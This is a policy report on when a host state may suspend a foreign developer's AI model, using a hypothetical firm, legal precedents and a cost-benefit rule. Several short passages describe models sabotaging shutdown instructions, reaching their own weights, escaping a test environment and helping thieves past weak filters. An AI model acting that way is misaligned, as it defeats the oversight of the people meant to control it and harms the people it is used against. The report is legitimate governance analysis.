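| DeepSeek, February 2025 | South Korea, as host | 15 days after the first questions | New downloads | Downloads back after 10 weeks |
| Grok's training, August 2024 | Ireland, as lead authority in the EU | 3 months after training began | Europeans' posts from that period | Permanent undertaking |
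| Grok's images, January 2026 | Indonesia, as host | About 2 weeks after the images began to spread | Grok's site and app in Indonesia | Lifted on conditions after 3 weeks |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Malaysia, as host | 8 days after the first notice | Grok's site and app in Malaysia | Lifted after 12 days |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | United Kingdom and EU, as hosts | Investigations opened on 12 and 26 January | Nothing cut off | Both still open when Indonesia lifted its block |

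The host states could act within days because they could see the problem without the company's help. An official can read a privacy notice or look at a picture on X. But if Larkfield's model were unusually good at breaking into payment systems, Brazil might not find out until the thefts began, and even then it would be hard to prove which model the thieves had used.

The companies' repairs were also fairly easy. OpenAI added notices and a form, and DeepSeek changed where it sent data. Their quick return is a poor guide to how long a model would be unavailable if its developer had to retrain it to remove a dangerous ability. These cases also do not show how much harm the orders prevented, since no one measured what would have happened without them. The table omits governments that negotiated quietly or decided against acting.

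Only the American order concerned a danger that might have become catastrophic, and it has the least published evidence of these cases. It shows that a home state can be severe with one of its own developers, which the bank research might not lead us to expect. But Lutnick acted to protect American security by keeping the models away from foreign military intelligence. None of these cases tests whether a home state would switch off a valuable model because it was hurting people in another country.

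## What should a host state have to show before it acts?

Host states cannot count on a home state to protect them, so they have good reason to keep their own emergency powers. But the American order against Anthropic gave developers reason to fear such powers, because Lutnick applied no published threshold and kept the right to reimpose the controls without a hearing. A host state's emergency power needs conditions that officials can meet within hours in a real emergency but would struggle to meet otherwise.

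Two American proposals, neither of which is law, would set similar conditions for the country's own developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). In November, California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

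Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to use it in the wrong ways. Answering both objections at once is hard because safeguards against misuse take time to satisfy.

Suppose three pieces of evidence about Larkfield's newest model reach a Brazilian regulator in the same week:

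- **A failed safety test.** A university team in São Paulo gets the model to break into a copy of a payment system in 6 of 20 attempts.
- **A reported incident.** A bank loses 40 million reais (about $7 million) and reports that the thieves' code looks like the model's work.
- **A leaked document.** A newspaper publishes a memo in which Larkfield's engineers warn that their filter against hacking requests works badly in Portuguese.

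### Serious and urgent harm

An emergency order cuts off hospitals and programmers as well as thieves, so a minor harm should not justify one. A fixed threshold makes it harder for a minister to declare an emergency over an embarrassment. The Kill Switch bill would let the government act if an AI system's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

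The objection to a threshold like this is that people have to die before anyone can use the power. The bill partly avoids the problem by listing warning signs that can appear before anyone is hurt, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Brazil would need a different list, because these signs concern models that escape control, and Larkfield's model may have done exactly what the thieves asked.

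A fixed sum is also a larger loss for a small economy than for a large one. $100 million is about 0.3% of Iceland's annual output, and the same share of American output would be more than $80 billion. A better test would be how much harm the host is likely to suffer, relative to its size, before the home authority acts. The theft of $7 million is far too small to justify suspending the model across Brazil, unless it is a sign that more thefts will follow.

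A danger can be serious without being urgent. The ordinary procedure lets a company answer the evidence before it loses customers, and a host state should skip it only if the harm will probably occur before the procedure ends. A danger can become urgent quickly, as it did when the memo leaked. If the filter had been weak for eight months without any criminal noticing, Brazil had time to investigate. Once the newspaper printed the memo, every criminal who read it knew to write to the model in Portuguese.

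A regulator can also make a matter urgent by neglecting it. If the university sent its results in March, a court might reasonably ask why the regulator waited until June to declare an emergency. But cancelling the order would make bank customers suffer for an official's delay. The court could instead shorten the order and require the regulator to finish the ordinary procedure quickly.

### Fidenato and the limits of precaution

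In a case about maize, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In 1998 the European Commission authorised MON 810, a genetically modified variety, after a scientific committee found no reason to expect harm. In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for an emergency ban and submitted studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission replied in May that it saw no urgent need for a ban, but asked the European Food Safety Authority to assess the studies by the end of September.

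Italy banned the maize in July without waiting for the answer. In September the Authority found no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures. Italy prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato and other growers for planting the maize despite the ban, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-111/16 Giorgio Fidenato and Others* (2017).

EU food law has two standards of evidence. The general standard, known as the precautionary principle, allows provisional measures when an assessment identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The other standard applies to genetically modified food that the EU has already authorised, and allows emergency measures only when it is "evident" that the product is likely to pose a serious risk.

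The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Fidenato and Others* (2017) that Italy could not use the general standard to avoid the stricter one. Italy needed new evidence based on reliable scientific data, and a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed. Untested assumptions were not enough, even for a temporary ban. The court reasoned that authorised products have already passed a scientific assessment, while the general standard also covers food that has never needed authorisation.

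GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) explains the result as pre-emption: once the EU has authorised a product, its rules leave member states little room to act. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), Michal Bobek, the court's adviser in the case, saw the stricter standard as a specific form of the precautionary principle for urgent cases. In his view, legislators had already decided how much precaution an authorised product needs, and a government could not add more.

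*Emergency Measures Against GMOs*, a commentary on the judgment, adds that newer EU law gives member states much more freedom to ban cultivation for reasons other than scientific risk. A government that cannot prove a danger may still get its ban by openly defending it as a policy choice. Brazil's congress could likewise reject Larkfield's model, but that would be ordinary legislation rather than an emergency measure.

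No authority has approved Larkfield's model as the EU approved the maize, so under the court's reasoning Brazil should face the weaker standard. If Brazil had agreed to accept American test results, it would be fair to require new evidence from Brazil before it acts. That requirement would also reward a home authority for testing thoroughly.

But a host learns less from the approval of a model than from the approval of a seed, because developers change a model's tools and filters after release and users keep finding ways past its safeguards. The stricter standard should therefore apply only to the version and the dangers that the home authority tested. If the Americans had tested the hacking filter only in English, the leaked memo about Portuguese would count as new evidence.

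### Acting while evidence is insufficient

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more permissive rule in its SPS Agreement, a treaty on food safety and animal and plant health. A member normally needs scientific evidence to restrict imports. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally on the "available pertinent information" (quoted in Lang 2008). The member must then seek the information it needs for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. Prevost (2005) describes these conditions as rigorous but realistic, and as a guard against protectionism.

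Japan lost two disputes that show how the conditions work. In one, it had required exporters to prove for each variety of a fruit that their treatment killed the codling moth, a pest. The WTO Appellate Body ruled in *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999) that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7 because it had neither sought the extra information it needed nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time.

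The second dispute, in 2003, concerned Japanese restrictions on American apples, which Japan feared would bring in fire blight, a plant disease. The WTO Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from scientific uncertainty. Scientists had studied fire blight so thoroughly that a proper risk assessment was possible, and the evidence pointed to a negligible risk. Japan could not keep its restrictions merely because some doubt remained. In a later dispute over hormones in beef, the Appellate Body accepted that new findings can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient.

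Article 5.7 would not govern a dispute about Larkfield, because the SPS Agreement deals with hazards such as pests, diseases and contaminated food. If a similar rule applied to AI, its first requirement, that the evidence be insufficient, would be easy to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, so the evidence about almost any new model is insufficient. Preventing abuse would therefore depend mostly on the other requirements. Brazil would need some information about this particular model and would have to keep investigating after it acted.

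| Evidence about Larkfield's model | Is it enough for a provisional measure? | Does it prove an evident and serious risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed safety test | Probably, if the copied payment system resembles a real one | Only if another team repeats the result and the attack would get past real defences |
| Reported incident | Yes, if records link the thieves to the model | Only if the model gave them something they could not easily get elsewhere, and more thefts are likely |
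| Leaked document | Enough for a narrow measure, if it is genuine | Not until someone tests the filter |

Small tests leave a wide margin of error. Six successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Even 12% would worry a bank, since thieves can try as often as they like.

Brazilian officials could easily check the memo by sending the model 200 hacking requests in English and the same 200 in Portuguese. If the model refused 98% of the English requests but only 60% of the Portuguese ones, Brazil would have its own evidence within a day.

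The Kill Switch bill would not let a failed test trigger an order. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the OpenAI breach that prompted the bill began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. There is a case for this exclusion because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and developers might choose easier tests if a bad result could close their service. But a failed test may be the only warning before there are victims. A host state could count a failed test as evidence once a second, independent team had repeated the result.

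### Has the home authority had its chance?

Brazil should normally ask the American authority first, because it could make Larkfield repair the model for everyone. Brazil should be able to act alone if that authority is unable or unwilling to help, or will take too long.

At present, Brazil could easily show that the United States is unable to act, because no American agency has a general power to suspend a model. The Kill Switch bill was still in committee on 26 November, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. It would be harder to prove that the United States is unwilling to act, and a Brazilian official would be reluctant to accuse the US government of not caring about Brazilians. A deadline avoids that accusation by allowing Brazil to act if the Americans have not done so by a certain hour, whatever their reasons.

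A home authority might respond by the deadline but take no action. *Fidenato* offers a way to deal with this. The Commission had told Italy that it saw no urgency, but it never took the formal decision that would have bound Italy. The court ruled that a member state in this position may adopt emergency measures, and may keep or renew them until there is an EU decision. Until then, national courts judge whether the state has enough evidence. The state must inform the Commission no later than when it acts.

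The American authority might also investigate and honestly conclude that the model was safe. Brazil should still be able to disagree, because the Americans may have given too little weight to harm in Brazil. But Brazil should then have to answer their findings with its own evidence.

California's proposal has a similar order of responsibility. The state could use its shutdown power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Brazil could ask Larkfield and the American authority on the same day, since asking one after the other would double the delay.

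### The least restrictive order

If Brazil can stop the thefts by blocking a few accounts, it has no good reason to cut off every hospital that uses the model. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company would have to be able to block suspicious accounts, disable individual capabilities, reduce the system's computing power, suspend access or shut the model down. Anadolu Agency adds that a company might also have to move services that depend on the model to an earlier version, which would help the hospitals. Officials would have to choose a measure proportionate to the danger.

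The incident at the bank might justify blocking the accounts the thieves used. After the failed test, Brazil might ask Larkfield to stop the model from running code for new customers. The weakness described in the memo might require only that the model temporarily refuse hacking requests in Portuguese.

Brazil can block the whole service by itself, but it needs Larkfield to carry out all these narrow measures, such as adjusting a filter in San Francisco. The regulator could therefore order the narrow change by a deadline and cut off Larkfield's access to Brazilian customers if it didn't comply. If Larkfield refused, it could hardly complain that the block was broader than necessary.

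### Protection and protectionism

Brazil may have other motives, such as helping a local rival of Larkfield. Trade law has a test for this in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which probably covers paid access to a model over the internet. If a suspension broke one of Brazil's GATS commitments, Brazil would need an exception.

Article XIV of the GATS has exceptions for measures necessary for purposes such as protecting health, keeping public order or preventing fraud. *General exceptions under the GATS* (Delimatsis and Gargne, 2020) describes these exceptions as part of a balance between trade and other public interests. The World Trade Organization text also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in similar conditions, and disguised restrictions on trade.

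The United States failed this part of the test in 2005, in a dispute with Antigua over online gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that American bans on remote betting were necessary to protect public morals. But an American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that it treated foreign companies the same way.

Brazil should therefore put local models through the same test. If a São Paulo company's model broke into the copied payment system in 5 of 20 attempts and stayed online, Brazil would have trouble explaining why six successes by a foreign model were an emergency. Equal treatment does not prove that an order is sensible, since a government can be too strict with everyone. And if only a foreign model is dangerous, Brazil should not have to suspend a harmless local one to appear fair.

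Article XIV bis, the security exception, gives governments more freedom. It allows a state to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. *Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) calls it a broad carve-out. In 2019 a WTO panel interpreting nearly identical wording in the agreement on goods held that a panel can check whether such an emergency exists and whether the state invoked its security interests in good faith.

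A foreign army's attack on Brazilian banks might qualify under WTO rules, but ordinary theft would not. The rules can discourage a protectionist order, but they cannot get one lifted quickly because a WTO case takes years.

### Notice, expiry and review

Larkfield cannot repair a fault that Brazil has not described. When the US government issued its order in June, it gave Anthropic no specific details of its national security concern, according to the company's account in AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Governments sometimes have good reason to withhold details, because a full explanation could teach criminals the attack. Brazil could publish a short statement of the danger and send the technical details to Larkfield and the American authority in confidence. It should do both when it issues the order, because advance notice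 could give the thieves time for one more theft.

The order should also end on a fixed date. Officials risk much more by lifting a ban than by leaving it in place, because they would be blamed for the next theft. If the order expires automatically, they have to justify renewing it. Two weeks would be a reasonable first limit. The GDPR allows three months, which may suit an investigation of privacy notices, but experts can test a model in days.

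Larkfield might try to wait out the two weeks without fixing anything. Brazil should be able to renew the order by showing what it has learned and what it still needs to know. If it has learned nothing because Larkfield withheld information, it should be able to renew on the original evidence.

A body other than the regulator needs to check the order while it is in force. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company could ask the Homeland Security secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could later go to a federal appeals court. Asking would not suspend the order, which protects the public in the meantime, but the official who issued the order would also be the first to review it.

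Even judges who know little about AI can ask whether the regulator had the evidence it claimed, considered a narrower order and treated local companies the same way. But a hasty judge could put a dangerous model back online, and judges will need independent experts for the technical questions. CalMatters reports that a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The state's advisers suggested that officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

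### Who pays for a mistake?

Liability would make Brazil's officials take account of losses abroad, as with damage to a foreign ship. But they would not have to compensate the victims if they wrongly did nothing, so having to pay for every mistaken suspension would make them more likely to wait.

The Intervention Convention's rule, under which a state pays only for the excessive part of its measures, would be a fair compromise. If a suspension cost Larkfield $32 million, and Brazil should have known that disabling one function would work as well and cost Larkfield only $5 million, Brazil would owe the $27 million difference.

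### When does waiting cost more than acting?

A simple rule can combine several of these conditions. The host should act if

p × e × h × t > c × t + k

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, h is the harm per day if it is, and e is the share of that harm the order would stop. The home authority needs t days before it acts. The suspension costs c per day, plus a fixed cost k for work such as moving customers to another model. The left side is the harm the host can expect to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the suspension.

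Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the harm would be $50 million a day, and a suspension order costs $2 million a day plus $12 million once. If the order stops all the harm, it prevents an expected $5 million a day. That is $3 million more than its daily cost, so it recovers the $12 million in four days. The host state should therefore expect a net benefit from acting if the home authority would need more than four days to act.

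If the order stops only half the harm, it prevents an expected $2.5 million a day, which is only $500,000 more than its daily cost. Acting then pays only if the home authority needs more than 24 days. The same calculation gives very different answers as the evidence changes:

| Chance that the danger is real | Order stops all the harm | Order stops half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 24 days | Never worthwhile |
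| 10% | More than 4 days | More than 24 days |
| 20% | More than 1.5 days | More than 4 days |

The rule assumes that the suspension lasts until the home authority acts. But if Brazil could find out within two days whether the danger was real, it could lift the order early after a false alarm. The false alarm would then do much less harm, and the 24-day figure would fall to about seven days. A host that can test models quickly therefore has a better case for acting early than one that must wait for someone else's report.

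The hardest number to choose is p. Officials might start by assuming that 2% of new models are this dangerous. If dangerous models fail the university's test six times as often as safe ones, the failed test raises p to about 11%. Officials should not then adjust fully for the leaked memo as well, because the failed test and the memo may both reflect the same weak filter.

The host may also leave out costs that others bear. If half of both costs fall on foreigners and Brazil ignores that half, acting seems worthwhile after a day and a half instead of four days. Liability is meant to correct this error, and a reviewing court could ask to see the costs the regulator used.

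### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose the danger, if real, also brings a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a $100 billion disaster, such as the permanent loss of a country's banking records. This adds $100 million a day to the expected harm. If the order prevents all the harm, the expected benefit of acting exceeds the cost when the home authority needs more than about 22 hours to act.

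The rule may still understate the difference, because Brazil can restore access once it learns that a suspension was a mistake, but it cannot restore the records if it waits too long. A temporary suspension keeps both choices open, which has some value when better evidence is coming. But a suspension can also do permanent harm, for example if a hospital loses a tool while treating patients.

Officials can abuse this argument to justify suspending any model at any time by imagining a large enough disaster. A 1 in 100,000 daily chance of losing $10 trillion also adds $100 million a day to the calculation, and nobody could rule out that the chance was really 1 in 10 million. The evidence requirement should therefore cover the disaster as well as the model. Brazil should have to explain how the model could destroy the records and show that at least the first steps work.

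### Emergency clauses compared

Existing and proposed emergency powers combine these conditions in different ways. Among the powers in the table, only the GDPR's has a fixed time limit, and only the Intervention Convention's has its own rule on compensation. The Kill Switch bill would create a home-state power, so it needs no test of whether another authority has failed to act.

| Power | What the state must show | Role of other authorities | How the measure ends or changes |
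|---|---|---|---|
| EU banking law, Article 43 | Financial instability that seriously threatens clients in the host state | The host can act while it waits for the home authority | It ends when it is obsolete or the home state reorganises the bank; the European Banking Authority can review it |
| GDPR, Article 66 | An urgent need to protect people in its territory | The authority informs the others promptly | It lasts at most three months; the European Data Protection Board can order final measures |
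| Intervention Convention | Grave and imminent danger, with major harm reasonably likely | The coastal state consults the flag state first, except in extreme urgency | It ends when it has achieved its purpose; arbitrators can award compensation for excessive damage |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 82 | Usually a breach that the firm has not corrected; under Article 82, a high-risk system that is dangerous although it complies | The national authority notifies the Commission and other member states | The Commission can decide whether it was justified |
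| EU law on authorised genetically modified food | An evident and serious risk, based on new evidence | The state informs the Commission and can act if the Commission has not | It can last until there is an EU decision; national courts can review it before then |
| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | Insufficient evidence for a full assessment, but some pertinent information | The state does not need the exporting country's consent | The state must review it within a reasonable time; a WTO panel can rule on it |
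| AI Kill Switch bill | A covered incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown | The Homeland Security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the intelligence director | The secretary can reconsider it; a federal appeals court can review it |

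## How much danger can a host state's order stop?

The decision rule for host states depends heavily on how much of the harm an order would stop. Larkfield has no office in Brazil, and the model would keep running elsewhere even if everyone in Brazil obeyed an order.

### Whom can Brazil order?

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, based partly on the earlier cases.

| Who receives the order | What stops | How quickly | What keeps running |
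|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's subsidiary or representative, if it has one in Brazil | Larkfield's own service to users who appear to be in Brazil | Hours, if Larkfield cooperates | Service abroad, and use by Brazilians who hide their location |
| App stores | New downloads in Brazil | Hours to days | Installed apps and the website |
| Network operators | Connections to Larkfield's known addresses | Days | Other companies' products that contain the model |
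| Cloud providers | The model as they sell it to Brazilian customers | Hours to days | Larkfield's own service and other clouds |
| Data centres in Brazil | Every copy on those machines, including copies serving foreigners | Minutes | Copies elsewhere, which can take over the requests |
| Brazilian businesses | Lawful use by banks, hospitals and other firms | Hours to weeks, depending on how much software relies on the model | Use by criminals |

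Geoblocking, in which the developer refuses users who appear to be in a certain country, is usually more precise than a network block. The developer can see a user's account and payment details, while a network operator mostly sees where the traffic is going. A week after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) reported that people were still reaching it by changing their network settings or using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another country. Nusantara Notes' *Grok blocked* (2026) reported that Grok also still worked inside X.

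Business software creates a similar gap. A clinic in Recife might use a program whose American supplier forwards requests to Larkfield. The Brazilian network operator would see only a connection to the supplier, and the clinic might not know which model it was using.

Cloud providers are easier to reach than Larkfield because the large ones have customers and often data centres in Brazil. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use these providers as enforcers that could refuse customers or disable systems that break the rules. Providers can also add their own controls. Ansari notes that Google checks pictures sent to Anthropic's models through its cloud for suspected child sexual abuse, in addition to Anthropic's filtering. Brazil could order a cloud provider to add a filter against hacking requests without waiting for Larkfield. But Heim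 and colleagues warn that AI work may move to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopt such rules.

An order to Brazilian businesses could prevent nearly all the harm from an error in lawful use, such as a model sometimes sending payments to the wrong account, but it would not stop a thief.

### Controls that one state can use alone

Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and finds that a state acting alone could use sixteen of them. Seven would be its main tools: metering requests, identifying customers, licensing access, filtering answers, limiting where the model runs or is available, capping use, and switching the service off. The other nine would support these. The remaining four are unavailable because no major provider offers them yet.

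Companies already run most of these controls for billing and security, so a government could require them fairly quickly. But a state can impose them on a foreign provider only if the provider sells or operates in its territory. The count is also weak evidence of how much harm the controls would prevent. The ratings for a state acting alone are Ansari's judgement, and no second rater checked them.

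### How well have blocks held?

When Italy cut off ChatGPT in 2023, people there searched for VPNs more often and made more use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found this by comparing Italy with other EU countries. Its data can't show how many of these people were trying to reach ChatGPT, or how many succeeded.

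OpenAI's own geoblock may have worked even less well among scientists. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They applied it to preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. They estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer it.

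More than 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, where many scientists want help with English, so demand may have been unusually high. The study also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use in the restricted ones. It doesn't show how much higher use would have been without the block, and it ends in March 2024, before OpenAI tightened its controls that July.

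Developers have become stricter, but well-funded users can still get through. In October 2026 Anthropic was closing the accounts of people in Hong Kong who used VPNs to reach Claude, according to CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026). A month earlier Anthropic had accused Chinese AI companies of getting round its geoblocks with thousands of fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to keep these companies out, so Brazil has little reason to expect better results from a geoblock that Larkfield sets up reluctantly.

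### A chatbot that helps local criminals

A host's order is most useful against a chatbot that people in the host country use through the developer's service. The share of harm it stops, which the decision rule calls e, is roughly

e = r × (1 − v) × (1 − s)

Here r is the share of the harm that comes from users the order covers, v is the share of that harm caused by people who get around the block, and s is the share of the remaining harm from covered users that continues because people switch to another model.

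Suppose people in Brazil cause 80% of the harm, those who evade the block cause 30% of that, and 20% of the rest continues through a rival model. The order then stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%, of the harm. With the costs and harm from the earlier example and a 10% chance of danger, the order is worth issuing only if the home authority needs more than 50 days to act.

Brazil should measure evasion by the share of harm that evaders cause, because those with the most to gain will try hardest to get round a block. If 95% of users give up, but the other 5% include thieves who cause 60% of the losses, v is 60%. The block would look successful in Larkfield's usage figures but leave most of the danger in place. It should work better against casual misuse, such as teenagers making sexual images of classmates, because many will give up at the first obstacle.

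### An agent that attacks from abroad

Suppose someone outside Brazil uses Larkfield's model to run an agent, a program that carries out a series of actions on its own, and the agent attacks Brazilian banks. Removing Larkfield from the Brazilian market would not stop the attack, because the person running the agent is not a Brazilian customer. The removal could also weaken the banks' defences.

Brazil could order network operators to block traffic from the attacking machines and banks to delay large transfers. If the agent was using rented computers in São Paulo, their owner could shut them down. These measures might limit the losses for a while, but the agent could continue from other machines.

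Larkfield could do more by finding and closing the attacker's account. Brazil could threaten to block Larkfield's service until it did, and this might be the best use of an emergency power here. But the threat would achieve nothing if the attacker had a copy of the weights and so did not need an account. Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty controls as inadequate against a state that runs a model on its own computers, and none as adequate.

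### A model that Larkfield uses only internally

Brazil has no service to block if Larkfield uses a model only for its own research. The model could still endanger Brazilians, for example if thieves stole its weights or if it escaped its test environment and attacked systems elsewhere. But Brazil might not know the model existed.

Brazil could act directly only if the model was running in a Brazilian data centre, and even then Larkfield could move the work abroad. Heim and colleagues want rules for computing providers to cover companies' own data centres too, so that an AI developer can't escape them by calling its work internal. That would help the state where the data centres are, which for Larkfield's training is the United States.

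Brazil could also threaten to suspend Larkfield's public products unless Larkfield paused the internal model. Carrying out the threat would cut off a service that might be safe, and if Larkfield agreed to the pause, Brazil would have no way to check that it had complied.

### A model that people have already downloaded

Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, no government can recall the copies, and the developer can't repair them remotely. The developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal will keep the dangerous one. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, including any filter that Brazil had persuaded the developer to build into the weights.

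An order still has some effect. Brazil could require local websites to remove the files, cloud providers to stop offering the model and businesses to stop using it. The largest models run on expensive specialised chips, so many people would be unable to use one in practice if Brazilian cloud providers dropped it. The order would have almost no effect on the use of a small model that runs on a laptop. A well-organised group could run either kind of model on computers abroad.

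This harm has to be prevented before the model is published, but the evidence that triggers a host state's emergency power will usually appear afterwards. If the developer is based elsewhere, the host needs the home authority to test the model first and delay its publication.

### Who else loses the model?

When a block works, everyone who relied on the model loses it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that Italian software developers complained in 2023 about losing a tool they used every day. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the disruption by comparing the public activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing software fell by about half for the first two working days of Italy's ban, then recovered.

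This effect was narrow. Releases are rare, the researchers found no significant change in the programmers' other output, and programmers who listed no organisation were unaffected. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% for affected users in Italy immediately after the ban. That estimate is probably too low, because some of them were still using ChatGPT.

A suspension would do more damage today than in 2023 where companies have built a model into their products. A programmer who lost access to a model in 2023 could go back to writing code by hand. A hospital whose software uses a model to sort urgent test results may no longer have enough staff to sort them by hand, and a bank may use the same model to spot fraud. Switching to another model takes time because someone has to test the replacement, which may make different mistakes.

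Governments could reduce this cost before any emergency by requiring hospitals, banks and other essential services to keep a tested fallback. In the earlier example, where the order stops all the harm, its benefits exceed its costs after four days. If fallbacks cut the one-off cost from $12 million to $3 million, that point comes after one day. The fallback should probably come from another developer, since an older Larkfield model might have the same fault or fall under the same order.

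### Smaller steps

Brazil could begin with a restriction that leaves most people with access:

| Restriction | Who keeps access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one function, such as running code | Everyone, for other tasks | Thieves may do that step with another tool |
| Stop new accounts | Existing users | Some thieves already have accounts |
| Cap the number of requests | Light users | Hospitals may hit the cap, while attackers spread their work over many accounts |
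| Admit only identified organisations | Hospitals, banks and other approved users | Individuals and small firms lose access, and thieves may steal an approved account |
| Move users to an older model | Everyone, with a less capable model | The older model may be dangerous too |

Developers could introduce some of these quickly. Ansari records that Anthropic already limits its smallest paying customers to 50 requests a minute and those in a higher tier to 4,000. Filters are harder to standardise because Anthropic filters answers on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a separate checking service that its business customers must call themselves. An order should therefore specify the result, such as refusing at least 98% of a set of test requests, and let each company choose the method.

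A narrow order can be worth more than a full suspension even if it stops slightly less harm. Suppose disabling code execution stops 40% of the harm, compared with 45% for the full suspension, but costs only $200,000 a day plus $1 million once. With the same 10% chance of danger, its expected benefit exceeds its cost after about 13 hours, compared with 50 days for the full suspension. If the thefts continue, Brazil can move to a stricter measure, and by then it will know more about how the thieves work.

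If the first theft could be catastrophic, Brazil should suspend the service first, then restore access to hospitals and other identified users as it learns more.

### Large and small markets

A developer facing an order can repair the model, withdraw from the country or ignore the order. Suppose a repair would cost Larkfield $100 million. If it earns $2 billion a year in the EU, it will repair the model to stay there. If it earns $30 million a year in a small country, it will probably leave. The small country can get the service withdrawn, which helps if local criminals are using the chatbot. But it can't get the repair, which would help against someone using the model to attack it from abroad.

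The EU also has more ways to put pressure on a company. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to *EU Designates ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under DSA* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI now has to meet the Act's systemic-risk duties, and the EU can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't. A small state would struggle to collect such a fine.

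A host state with a large market can't be sure that companies will comply quickly. Anews' *France orders Meta, Telegram, and X to block sanctioned Russian media accounts* (2026) reports that on 30 November France's media regulator gave Meta, X and Telegram 72 hours to block French users' access to the accounts of certain Russian media outlets and individuals under EU sanctions. The regulator had already asked in May and July, but the companies had either not answered or only stopped the accounts from earning money. Those earlier requests don't show how the companies will respond to a formal order, but a six-month delay would be far too long if a model were helping thieves.

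Small countries may benefit when the EU gets Larkfield to repair a model, since updating it for everyone might be easiest. But if the repair is a filter that annoys customers, Larkfield could apply it only in Europe. Small countries could also act together. If four countries' markets were each worth $30 million to Larkfield, leaving all four would cost it more than the $100 million repair, as long as none accepted a separate deal.

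## How could authority over AI developers be divided?

An alliance of small countries would be stronger if its members agreed on its terms before an emergency. Researchers, chief executives and governments have proposed such terms for much larger groups of countries. Their plans differ mainly in whose inspectors the other countries would have to trust, and in what a country could do if it didn't trust them.

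### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) offers the most detailed plan. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. The organization would check whether the United States regulates Larkfield properly, while the American regulator would check Larkfield itself. The plan excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies.

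It would work in five steps:

1. Governments agree minimum standards for national regulation, with advice from companies and outside experts.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. It might require licences for the largest training runs, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits each state's laws and its ability to enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
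4. Certified states refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states AI chips.
5. A state that fails to apply these trade bans loses its own certificate.

The last step is optional, but it addresses a common weakness of treaties. A member that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade, so each member would rather leave the punishment to others. Under this rule, a member that did not punish a rule-breaker would be punished too.

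Leaving inspection to the home state also protects secrets. International inspectors who examined Larkfield could learn how it trains its models, which rival governments would want to know. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, but the state would impose any penalties itself.

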